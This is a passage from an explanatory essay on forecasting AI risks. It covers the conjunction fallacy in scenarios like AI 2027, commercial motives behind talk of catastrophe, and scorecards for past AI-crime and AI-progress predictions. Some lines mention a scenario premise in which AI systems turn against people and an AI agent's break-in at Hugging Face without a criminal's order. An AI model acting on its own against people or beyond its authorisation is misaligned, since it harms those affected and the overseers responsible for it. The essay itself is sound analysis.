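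Adding vivid detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break that people could picture. But an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone, since every case of the first is also a case of the second.

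A scenario like AI 2027 needs several things to go a certain way. Suppose it has five premises:

- A company automates AI research by a given date.
- A rival state steals the model.
- Both governments believe that the leader will dominate.
- Neither agrees to slow down.
- The resulting systems turn against people.

If a scenario has five steps, and each is 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing might well overestimate this probability and guess 70 per cent.

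The 17 per cent figure does not show that the outcome is unlikely, either. Catastrophe might not require the theft, and dropping that premise raises the figure to 24 per cent (0.7⁴). Other routes may also lead to catastrophe. If there were three independent routes, each with a 17 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 42 per cent.

Scenario writers often say in their defence that they want to prepare people, not predict. Europol can use this defence consistently, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) can use it only in part, because they state in *AI 2027* that their goal is "predictive accuracy". Still, they describe the story as one of many possible futures, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, not the year by which they thought the odds were even. The two can differ a lot.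 If 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and each of the next eight years has 10 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until 2030.

Even when scenarios are meant only for preparation, planners need at least a rough idea of which are more likely, because preparing for one leaves less time and money for the others. A police force that spends its training budget on hijacked care robots, for example, has less to spend on training for invoice fraud.

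### Who benefits from talk of catastrophe

Some critics think AI companies encourage frightening scenarios because these make their products seem powerful and invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, which draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

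Casper and colleagues describe the opposite commercial interest. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades insisting that the evidence was too weak to act on, and AI companies could gain from the same kind of delay. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 call for evidence-based policy, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI businesses that the article didn't list. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them.

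Companies' behaviour doesn't fit either account neatly. OpenAI's leaders have warned of catastrophe, yet in 2024 the company opposed a Californian bill meant to prevent one. Commercial motives also can't explain scenarios from Europol or University College London. Todd's comparison of forecasts gives a rough measure of how much self-interest distorts predictions about capability. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of the advances they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

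### How the crime predictions turned out

Two well-known attempts to foresee the misuse of AI are now old enough to check. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published in February 2018, covered about the next five years. The 2019 crime ranking from University College London (UCL) covered the next 15 years, to 2034.

| Prediction | What has happened | Result |
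|---|---|---|
| Fake voices and video used to impersonate people (both) | Fraudsters have stolen millions this way, though reported losses from cloned relatives are small | Hit |
| Automated, tailored phishing (both) | AI equalled human experts in a 2024 trial, and police believe fraudsters use it | Hit, slightly late for the 2018 report |
| Automated discovery of software flaws (2018) and cyberattacks that use machine learning (UCL, middle group) | AI became very good at both in 2026 | Hit, but years late for the 2018 report and ranked too low by UCL |
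| Automated negotiation with ransom victims (2018) | An extortionist used Claude in 2025 to help set demands | Partial hit |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons (UCL, high concern) | No well-documented attack | Open |
| A cleaning robot that recognises and kills a minister (2018) | Nothing similar on record | Miss |
| AI-made sexual images of children (not in the UCL ranking) | The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 videos in 2025 | Omission |
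| Agents that attack without an order from a criminal (in neither) | The break-in at Hugging Face | Omission |

The forecasts were most clearly right about impersonation. In March 2019, a month after the UCL workshop, a British energy company sent €220,000 to fraudsters who had imitated its parent company's chief executive by phone, apparently with AI. The wrong forecasts mostly concern machines that move, which have spread more slowly than software. Attack drones are an exception, but armies have used them far more than criminals have.

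The omissions are more serious, because planners can't prepare for a crime that isn't on the list. Sexual images of children are one of the few areas where the marginal effect of AI is well documented. The 2018 report covered only deliberate misuse, so it intentionally excluded agents acting on their own.

Neither work gave probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts properly. The usual method squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 per cent gets a penalty of 0.01 (0.1²) and a forecast of 10 per cent gets 0.81 (0.9²). Counting how many of the predicted dangers came true is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a long list will nearly always include some that do.

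### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

Numerical forecasts can be checked more strictly. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who had made many such forecasts himself, compared 18 months of them with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September |
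| METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
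| Large effects on GDP and jobs by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No |

Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd's early forecasts were also too slow, largely because it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. They often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

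Some forecasters did well over a shorter period, so eighteen months of unexpectedly fast progress don't prove that forecasts will always be too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. The large error, which was also the most serious one for anyone planning against cybercrime, was on a test of hacking, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

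AI 2027 overestimated the speed of progress, but by less than many readers expected. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Programming scores had lagged behind the scenario, while revenue ran ahead of it. The scenario has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

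The graders were scoring their own predictions, though they published each one alongside its result. Their figures cover test scores, computing power and money, so they don't test the scenario's claims about spies, generals and presidents. Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) gives a reason to judge those claims separately. It predicted the rise of chatbots well, but it also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would have split the internet into rival political territories by now.
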